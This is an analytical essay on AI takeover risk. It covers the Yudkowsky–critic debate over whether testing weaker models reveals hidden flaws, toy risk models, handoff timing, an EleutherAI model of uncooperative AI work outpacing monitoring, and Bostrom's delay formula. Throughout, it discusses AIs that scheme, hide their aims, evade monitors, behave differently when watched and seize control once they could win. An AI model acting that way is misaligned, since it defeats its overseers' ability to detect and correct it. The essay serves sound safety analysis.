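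### A flaw that testing cannot show

Some invented numbers show how much testing can achieve before the crossing. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a company's methods would leave a fatal flaw in the first AI that could win. In 50 of those 60 percentage points, the flaw would also show up in weaker AIs. In the other 10, it would appear only after the crossing. If each round of testing and repair halves the visible part, the risk after *n* rounds is

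10 + 50/2^*n* percent.

The last column of the table assumes that each round also removes a tenth of the remaining hidden risk.

| Rounds | Testing affects only visible flaws | Each round also removes a tenth of the hidden risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 35% | 34% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 3.5% |

Five rounds remove about four fifths of the risk, so a company would be foolish to skip them. But the first round removes 25 percentage points and the sixth removes less than one. However many rounds the company runs, the risk stays at or above 10% unless testing also reveals something about the hidden part. Testing might reveal this if researchers learned to read an AI's aims from its internal activity and the method also worked on AIs trying to hide their aims.

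In this example, slowing from thirty times the recent pace to three times would remove most of the risk, and slowing further would remove very little. By the earlier estimate, a year's worth of progress has room for eight rounds at the recent pace, five at triple that pace, two at ten times and none at thirty times. The risk at the crossing would then be 10.2% at the recent pace, 11.6% at triple, 22.5% at ten times and 60% at thirty times.

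The result depends far more on how the original 60% divides between visible and hidden risk. If 10 points were visible and 50 hidden, five rounds would leave a risk of just over 50%. Two people could therefore agree on the initial risk, the speed of progress and the value of testing, and still reach estimates of 12% and 50%. Christiano's case for trial and error assumes something like the division that leads to 12%, while Yudkowsky's warning assumes something closer to the one that leads to 50%.

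### Do small steps make the crossing familiar?

One reply to Yudkowsky is that a gradual takeoff makes each crossing resemble the last. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* collects several versions of this reply (FOOM is a nickname for the intelligence explosion). The philosopher Will MacAskill says there that people should ask whether humans can align or control an AI slightly below human level, then whether humans and that AI together can manage the next one, and so on, rather than whether humans can align a vastly superhuman AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything before it.

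A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested treating "first" as a matter of degree, so that an attempt is less of a first the more it resembles the earlier attempts taken together. If the AI that could win differs only slightly from twenty AIs that people have already examined, it is a first attempt in a fairly weak sense. One commenter on the collection of replies compared alignment to car safety, which nobody expects to solve once and for all. Engineers keep making cars safer, and the cars only have to be safe enough.

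Another commenter answered with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart because rubber seals in a booster had become too cold before launch. The seals either held back the hot gas or let it through. Small changes can break oversight in a similar way. For example, a monitoring program that can't recognize sarcasm might interpret an AI's reasoning correctly until the AI began to use it.

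Yudkowsky's side mainly answers that two AIs can be nearly identical while their situations differ. The AI that could win may have almost the same training as last month's model, which would have failed if it had tried. If both are scheming, only the newer one has a good reason to act. The test would then change suddenly even though the AIs had barely changed, because the company would learn for the first time whether its earlier successes had been real. Training against scheming might also have taught the AIs to hide it better.

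How suddenly the incentive changes depends partly on what the AI would lose by waiting. Suppose a company replaces its models every two months, and a misaligned model thinks it has a 10% chance of winning now. If its replacement will have different aims, the model may never get a better chance, so it might try. It would fail nine times out of ten, and people would have seen a real attempt and survived it. Yudkowsky's concealing AI can wait because it expects its position to improve. But a company relies on its AIs to help build their successors, which gives a misaligned model a chance to pass on its aims. If it could do that, it would lose very little by waiting.

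Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has pressed Yudkowsky on this point. In his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, he recommends the book to a general audience but says it didn't persuade him because it fails to address crucial counterarguments. Elsewhere he argued that, if AI improves gradually, it matters whether researchers would have found the dangerous behaviour in weaker models had they looked harder. In the invented example, this means asking how many of the 10 hidden points they could have found that way.

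### Is there a single threshold?

Collier also doubts that there is a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. She calls takeover a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world it is in. In many takeover stories, an AI designs a biological weapon or invents new biotechnology. The biologists she spoke to were extremely sceptical that this could work without many slow real-world experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of ability in which AIs outperform human experts but can't defeat humanity by themselves. What happens in that range would depend on how people respond, both on their own and working with other AIs.

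In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, also reject the sharp line between "before" and "after". They give Microsoft as an example of something in between, because nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't easily take over the world. They also imagine people genetically engineering ever more intelligent humans, who would eventually be able to defeat everyone else. The many intermediate generations would give people time to notice problems and adjust. Barnett added in the discussion of the Collier review that there may never be a single AI that people have to get right. He expects successive waves of AIs to take on more and more control, with developers correcting the faults of each wave in the next.

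If they are right, people can raise the threshold. Better computer security, faster detection of new diseases, and other AIs watching for trouble would require an AI to be more capable before it could win. Direct control would last longer, and the window would open later, perhaps after AIs were good enough for a handoff.

Yudkowsky's side answers that even if AIs gain power gradually, there is still a first point at which they could win together. The book imagines thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting for the right day. Its online supplement compares them to enslaved dragons, which will roast their masters once fully grown, however quickly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

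A stronger answer is that if people are safe only because some AIs restrain others, they are relying on the defending AIs to be trustworthy. The first time the defenders and the other AIs could win by joining forces is another crossing that nobody can rehearse. Yudkowsky adds that if a plan to make AIs check one another fails badly enough, nobody will be left to try a different plan.

A blurred threshold could also make it harder to know when to stop. One commenter argued that the point of no return may come long before any takeover, without a clear signal. Others in the same discussion had already objected that a ban on AI development would crash the stock market. The commenter doubted that this concern was a consideration five years earlier, and asked whether it would be stronger or weaker in another five.

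A gradual transition may also replace one large risk with many small ones, which helps only if the risks shrink quickly. Suppose the first crossing carries a 10% risk and the *n*th carries 10%/*n*. The total risk is 26% after ten crossings and 53% after a thousand, and it keeps rising towards 100%. If the *n*th crossing carries 10%/*n*² instead, the total never exceeds about 16%. Trustworthy successors would have to reduce the risk at least that reliably from one generation to the next.

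So the threshold can probably be moved and may be hard to see, but it could still exist. Barnett also assumes that people can still correct each wave of AIs after earlier waves have gained a lot of power, which Yudkowsky doubts.

### Can evidence test the claim?

Barnett and colleagues' most basic objection is that the thesis isn't tested against evidence. They argue that nobody can show a theory to be false if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent AIs. Millions of people use AIs every day in situations that never appeared in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour reveals little about an AI's motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies could be poisoned, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. They also point out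 that AIs became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5, because OpenAI released models, observed problems and fixed them.

A reader replied to Barnett and colleagues that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic because the behaviour in question may not appear until AIs are very capable. If a person can think of pretending to go along with training, a future AI could too, even if today's models can't. Yudkowsky has answered similar criticism by saying that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than what happens along the way. His defenders add that both he and the optimists predict good behaviour before the crossing, so observing it doesn't favour the optimists' theory over his.

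How much a clean test record proves depends on how often a schemer would fail. Suppose an AI is initially judged equally likely to be scheming or aligned, and an aligned AI would always pass the company's tests. If a schemer had a 95% chance of passing them all, a clean record would lower the probability of scheming only from 50% to 49%. If the chance were 30%, the probability would fall to 23%. Researchers could roughly estimate this chance by testing deliberately misaligned models, like those Anthropic wants them to build. These models would be weaker than the AIs that matter, so the estimate might not apply to those AIs, but it would make the dispute at least partly testable.

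The critics are right that an untested theory can't justify near certainty. If the case for doom needs five separate steps and each has a 90% chance of being correct, the conclusion has a 59% chance. But a policy of caution doesn't require near certainty, and the critics' own evidence has the gap that Yudkowsky describes. Cars and planes became safer because their failures left people alive to learn from them, and the improvements from GPT-1 to GPT-5 were all made to AIs that couldn't have won against humans. The comparison with cookies relies on people's long experience of what colleagues do when they could get away with murder, and people have no such experience with AIs.

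### What the dispute turns on

The most important disagreement is over whether AIs would behave differently once they could win. If they wouldn't, crossing the threshold would be much like any other release, and its sharpness would hardly matter. If they would, the outcome depends on how well lessons from weaker AIs carry over and on whether anyone sees a failed attempt first.

There is some evidence on each of these points, none of it decisive. AISI found that models sometimes act differently when monitored, which suggests that AIs can adapt their behaviour to their circumstances, but not that they are waiting for a chance to take over. The improvements Anthropic reported in 2026 held across more than one model, but people could still correct all of those models. The threshold may be much clearer to an AI that judges its own chances well than to the people watching it. In that case, the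 AI would see a definite point at which acting became worthwhile, while people would see a gradual increase in ability.

If AIs would change their behaviour in this way, more ordinary testing would do little about the flaws that matter most. Researchers would need methods to detect an AI's aims before it acts on them. A slower takeoff would help mainly by giving them time to develop and check such methods on AIs that still couldn't win.

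## Is a longer window safer?

An extra month before the window, while a company's AIs still can't defeat it, lets the company develop ways of detecting their aims with little added risk from the AIs. If the extra month comes inside the window, after the company has lost direct control, the staff can still do safety work, probably with more capable AIs, but all month they depend on a model that could defeat them.

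Suppose a handoff today would carry a 30% risk of disaster, and each month of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. Suppose also that each month without direct control carries a separate 2% chance of disaster. The table shows the chance of avoiding disaster altogether.

| Months of work before the handoff | All before control is lost | All after control is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
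| 6 | 84% | 74% |
| 12 | 92% | 72% |
| 24 | 98% | 60% |

Before control is lost, more work always helps. Afterwards, working for about six months is best, and a company that takes two years does worse than one that hands off at once. But the work may go faster inside the window. If it went three times as fast there, six months would give 85%, about as good as six months beforehand. The alignment roadmap recommends pausing late, which relies on something like this speedup.

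### Risk per month and risk per step

The 2% monthly risk that correction fails is what the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* calls a state risk, one that grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. A step risk, such as the risk that correction fails with each new model, comes from moving into a new situation. The distinction seems to go back to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

If a company faces a constant 2% chance of disaster each month and no other risk, it has a 98% chance of surviving one month, about 78% for a year and about 48% for three years. If the risk instead comes from each step in capability, a company that takes three steps with a 5% risk each has about an 86% chance of surviving, whether the steps take three weeks or three years. Hurrying to a trustworthy successor therefore makes the company safer only in the first case.

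In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the distinction to technology as a whole. If each level of technology carries a certain risk per year, the total risk from a level is the annual risk divided by the speed at which civilisation passes through it, so doubling the speed halves the total. They conclude that faster progress usually makes long-run survival more likely, provided that later levels are safe enough for survival to be possible.

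Inside the window, this favours speed only if the window ends with a trustworthy successor. A company that rushes from one model it can't control to a stronger one is still in danger. Safety also has to speed up along with capability. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, technology adds to the danger while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce a fair chance of survival to zero. The human part of safety research may well follow such a schedule.

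According to the paper, speed makes no difference to step risk if the danger of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. But if running many experiments at once makes them more dangerous, faster progress raises the total step risk while lowering the state risk, so some intermediate pace is safest, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

For example, suppose that taking one step a month carries a step risk of 5% a month, and that doubling the pace quadruples this monthly risk. With a state risk of 2% a month as well, the chance of surviving three steps is roughly:

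| Pace | Time for three steps | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps a month | 3 weeks | 54% |
| One a month | 3 months | 81% |
| One every seven weeks | 5 months | 83% |
| One every six months | 18 months | 68% |
| One a year | 3 years | 48% |

The best pace in this example is one step every seven weeks, but going somewhat faster is only slightly worse. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That result concerns a civilisation that already lives with dangerous technology, not a company that could still stop before it loses control.

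### Which kind of risk is it?

A developer could get some evidence of whether the risk is a state risk or a step risk by leaving models unchanged for several months and recording minor failures, such as attempts to get around a restriction. If it recorded 60 failures across models kept for six months each, a state risk would produce about ten in each month after release, while a step risk would produce most of them in the first month or so. The developer would have to keep the models' permissions, workload and monitoring the same throughout, because changes in those could produce either pattern.

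Some dangers clearly grow with time, such as a rival catching up, a spy stealing the model, or a war starting. The risk that training has produced a schemer depends more on the number of models trained than on the time elapsed, because each new model could be one.

Redwood Research describes other dangers that depend on how much work the AIs do. Ideas that spread among the AIs, or long reflection on their own situation, could gradually change their aims. A malicious input that hijacks one AI could also spread to others. AIs that run at 30 times human speed do two and a half years of thinking in a month, so running fewer of them, or running them less, might reduce these risks without changing the number of months or steps.

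Real companies probably face all of these at once. A record of minor incidents would help tell them apart, but it would reveal nothing about a scheming AI that waits to act.

### The case for an early handoff

Greenblatt's argument for handing off early starts from a fixed lead. The company has to divide it among training its AIs, checking them, and letting them work on outside risk. Each choice affects the danger differently:

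- More training produces more capable AIs, which are probably more likely to scheme and certainly better at it.
- More checking and retraining makes it less likely that the AIs are schemers, but leaves them just as capable if they are.
- More human oversight during the work makes scheming harder to carry out, but the AIs have to wait for people to catch up.

If the remaining work requires a speed-up of 100 to 500 times, the company can't wait that long. It then has no protection against a schemer after the handoff, so it needs AIs that are unlikely to be schemers. This favours the weakest AIs that can do the job. Their test results are easier to trust, and they take less time to train, which leaves more time for checking and for the work itself.

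Delay can make this much harder. Suppose the invented company has a lead of 26 weeks. It plans ten weeks of training and eight of checking, which leaves its AIs the eight weeks they need to deal with a rival. If the checks overrun by four weeks, the AIs have only four weeks to do eight weeks of work. The company could train a version that works twice as fast, but if the training takes two weeks, the new version will have two weeks to do work that takes it four. Another round of training would use up the rest of the lead, leaving the company with a stronger AI, less evidence about it, and no time to use it.

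Redwood Research thinks companies may put off the handoff and keep scaling partly because handing off sounds more frightening than building a stronger AI. Training past the minimum needed for a handoff also risks a developer under pressure deploying a model it knows to be a schemer. Still, Greenblatt would much prefer to gain more time before the handoff, and he proposes the early handoff for companies that can't.

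One of the argument's weaknesses is its assumption that handing over to schemers after one month is no worse than doing so after six. A later handover leaves more time for an unplanned rescue, such as an agreement between governments or a setback for the rival. If the chance of such a rescue were 5% each month, the chance of one occurring in five extra months would be about 23%.

The argument also assumes a company that is willing to slow down, since one racing at full speed would not use the time it saved for checking. And it doesn't deal well with the danger that a chief executive or a government uses the AIs to seize power. The AIs' strategic skill would also help with seizing power, and oversight doesn't constrain the people who run it.

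Larger models could even be less likely to scheme. Much scheming may come from badly designed training tasks and careless grading, and larger models that learn from fewer examples could train on a smaller, better set. Some AIs might also have bad aims that they haven't yet worked out because they don't reflect enough. Improving their conceptual reasoning, which a handoff requires, could then make a harmless system start scheming.

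The risk of theft strengthens the case, because a thief gains more by stealing a stronger model. But the conclusion depends on so many unknown quantities that it is better evidence against automatic delay than for any particular date.

### What if the AIs slow things down?

Trustworthy AIs might find the pace of progress after a handoff as alarming as people did and slow it within weeks, though people usually imagine it speeding up, since the need for speed was the reason for the handoff. To succeed where people had failed, the AIs would need some advantage, such as greater skill at negotiating and at designing agreements that each side can check. Current systems probably couldn't trust one another's promises by reading one another's code, as some writers propose AIs could, because nobody wrote these systems line by line and they can't interpret their own weights.

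The AIs might also return decisions to people. Redwood Research wants people to keep the long-run choices in any case, such as how to govern the Earth, and the first AIs would consider whether anyone should build more capable successors. If AI development stopped at a modest level of capability and the first AIs arranged a pause, they could spend years finding out what people want before anyone built more capable ones.

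This would change what it means for the window to close. In the earlier picture, the first trustworthy successors start a chain of ever more capable ones, and people never take charge again. If the AIs slow down instead, they need less of the company's lead, because they are no longer trying to outrun a rival. If they return decisions to people, people still won't have direct control, since the AIs could win if they tried. But people would decide with help that deserved their trust. People could also reopen the window by ordering a stronger AI that nobody knew how to make trustworthy.

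Handing the job back to people would require people who could still do it. Institutions can formally survive while their staff lose the skills, and reviewing an AI's proposals doesn't give anyone practice at making and carrying out a plan. The better the AIs perform, the less anyone notices the loss. A plan that relies on handing back would therefore have to include keeping people in practice during the years when their work seems least necessary.

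### A contest instead of a handoff

A handoff can be gradual. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* introduces a 2026 model in which people keep or lose control over time, as two kinds of AI work compete. Cooperative work makes the next AIs easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative work makes this harder. One AI can do both, so the model counts tasks instead of AIs.

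Its main variable is *q*, the uncooperative share of the AI work that goes into building AI. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, and one unit passes whenever that labour grows about 2.7-fold. Writing *q*′ for the change in *q* per unit,

*q*′ = *γ*(*U*/*N* − *q*).

*N* is all new work, *U* is the uncooperative part of it, and *γ* is the rate at which new AIs replace old ones. So *q* moves towards the uncooperative share of whatever AIs and people are producing now. That part is

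*U* = (1 − *x*)[*c*(1 − *q*) + *hH* + *kq*].

The first term in the square brackets is "leakage", the uncooperative work that cooperative AIs produce by accident. The second is leakage from people, which shrinks as AI labour grows because *H* is human labour relative to AI labour. The third is uncooperative work that leads to more uncooperative work. Developers have learned to fix a share *x* of misbehaviour, and the rest goes unfixed.

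That share depends on three stocks: misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed (*D*), misbehaviour they have fixed (*F*), and everything that keeps misbehaviour out of sight (*E*). The equations are

*x* = *F*/(*D* + *F* + *E*)

*D*′ = *M*/*N* − *ρD* − *D*

*F*′ = *ρD* − *F*

*E*′ = *V*/*N* − *E*.

People and cooperative AIs produce new monitoring, *M*, and developers fix documented problems at the rate *ρ*. Growth itself causes some of the new evasion, *V*, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch, and uncooperative AIs produce the rest. The last term in each of the three growth equations accounts for old tools covering a shrinking share of a growing system.

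Cooperation by AIs reinforces itself, and so does a lack of it. Cooperative AIs improve monitoring, which leads to more fixes and more cooperative AIs. Uncooperative AIs weaken monitoring, so more of their own work survives into the next generation.

EleutherAI estimates that developers currently observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of tasks and detect about half of all misbehaviour, which makes *q* about 5%. Leakage is about 6% for both people and AIs, uncooperative work replicates as well as cooperative work, and evasion is twice as effective as monitoring. With these values, *q* rises to about 25%.

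The equations show this. When *q* is 25% and human labour no longer matters, leakage adds about 0.05 to uncooperative new work and self-copying adds 0.25. Fixes stop 19% of that total, which leaves 0.24. All new work adds up to 0.96, because some fixes discard work. The uncooperative share of new work is therefore still 25%, so *q* does not change.

EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. The forecast depends heavily on the inputs:

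| Change to the central estimate | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half the leakage from AIs | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work copies itself 30% less well | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Just under 10% |
| Known faults fixed six times as fast | Just under 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour copies itself | About 1.5% |

Faster fixing alone can't bring the share below about 8%, because people can't fix what they haven't seen. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, 35% of the simulated futures stayed below 10%. Letting leakage and self-copying fluctuate over time lowered that 35% to between 20% and 29%, because a bad period can do lasting harm while a good one adds little lasting safety.

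Takeoff speed doesn't affect these results, because they assume that monitoring, fixing and the replacement of old AIs all speed up together with AI labour. A fast takeoff and a slow one therefore go through the same values of *q* on different dates, much as with a pure step risk. EleutherAI notes that takeoff speed would matter if some of these processes kept to a human pace.

In the published figures, known faults currently halve about every four months, while AI labour doubles in about five. If fixing stayed at that pace and AI labour doubled only every two and a half years, developers would fix faults six times as fast relative to growth, enough to bring the share of uncooperative work under 10%. If AI labour doubled every month, they would fix faults far more slowly relative to growth than in the central case, and uncooperative work would take over entirely. So a longer transition helps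 in this model if the human part of safety work is the slow part.

In the model, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if developers observe no more misbehaviour when AI labour reaches the level of human labour than they do today. It falls to 29% if they observe more. But every good path in the simulations has a bad one that looks almost the same, so a clean record never proves that things are going well.

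The model's largest weakness is that it treats all of today's misbehaviour as self-reproducing, which is mostly untrue so far. EleutherAI expects this to become truer, but the last row of the table shows how much the result depends on that. The model also holds leakage constant, and it works poorly once uncooperative AIs are numerous enough to fight back instead of hiding. It therefore can't address Yudkowsky's worry about the first AI that could win. But it does give a reason to doubt that a company can get everything right for one handoff and then relax, because *q* settles at the same level whether it starts high or low.

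### The cost of waiting

People also die during the wait, and none of these models include those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how much risk people alive today should accept for that chance. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and would have 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. He also assumes that a failed launch kills everyone. He leaves future generations for later work.

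If the only choice is between launching now and never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever the risk is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. If people can wait while the risk falls, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The formula gives these delays:

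| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and falls slowly. The best delay is longer for people who care less about the distant future and shorter for those who expect a much better life afterwards.

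Bostrom then lets the speed of safety work vary. He expects a burst of progress for weeks or months once researchers have the actual system to study, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests make the pause more useful if the developer launches sooner when they go well and later when they don't.

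This resembles the roadmap's late pause, but in Bostrom's model the AI can cause a catastrophe only when people launch it. That assumption fits a system its developer can still contain. In the window, the system could act during the pause, so every month of the pause would carry a risk that the model leaves out.

The model also overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. A one-year delay would therefore mean about a third as many deaths as the model assumes. At a 20% risk, the formula favors waiting only if a year's work would cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points, but half a point would be enough with the actual death rate.

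In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects mainly to what the paper leaves out. Many people care about future generations, and he thinks few would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which the paper never mentions. Another critic points out that the 97% threshold would equally justify killing 97% of people so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years.

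In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, readers said that a badly aligned AI, or one that served a few powerful people, could leave many others worse off than dead. Some also thought that ordinary medical research might extend lives without the gamble on superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. In reply to the broader criticism, he said that he was working out what one moral view implies and that he doesn't hold that view all things considered.

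He also warns that a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into secret military projects, or let computing power accumulate and make takeoff faster afterwards. He finds a pause relatively attractive if a leading company uses its own lead to pause, because the pause ends automatically when a rival catches up.

The case for haste depends most on counting only people who are alive now. Bostrom, citing his own 2003 paper, says that if future people also count, even very long delays can be worth it when they reduce the risk of extinction.
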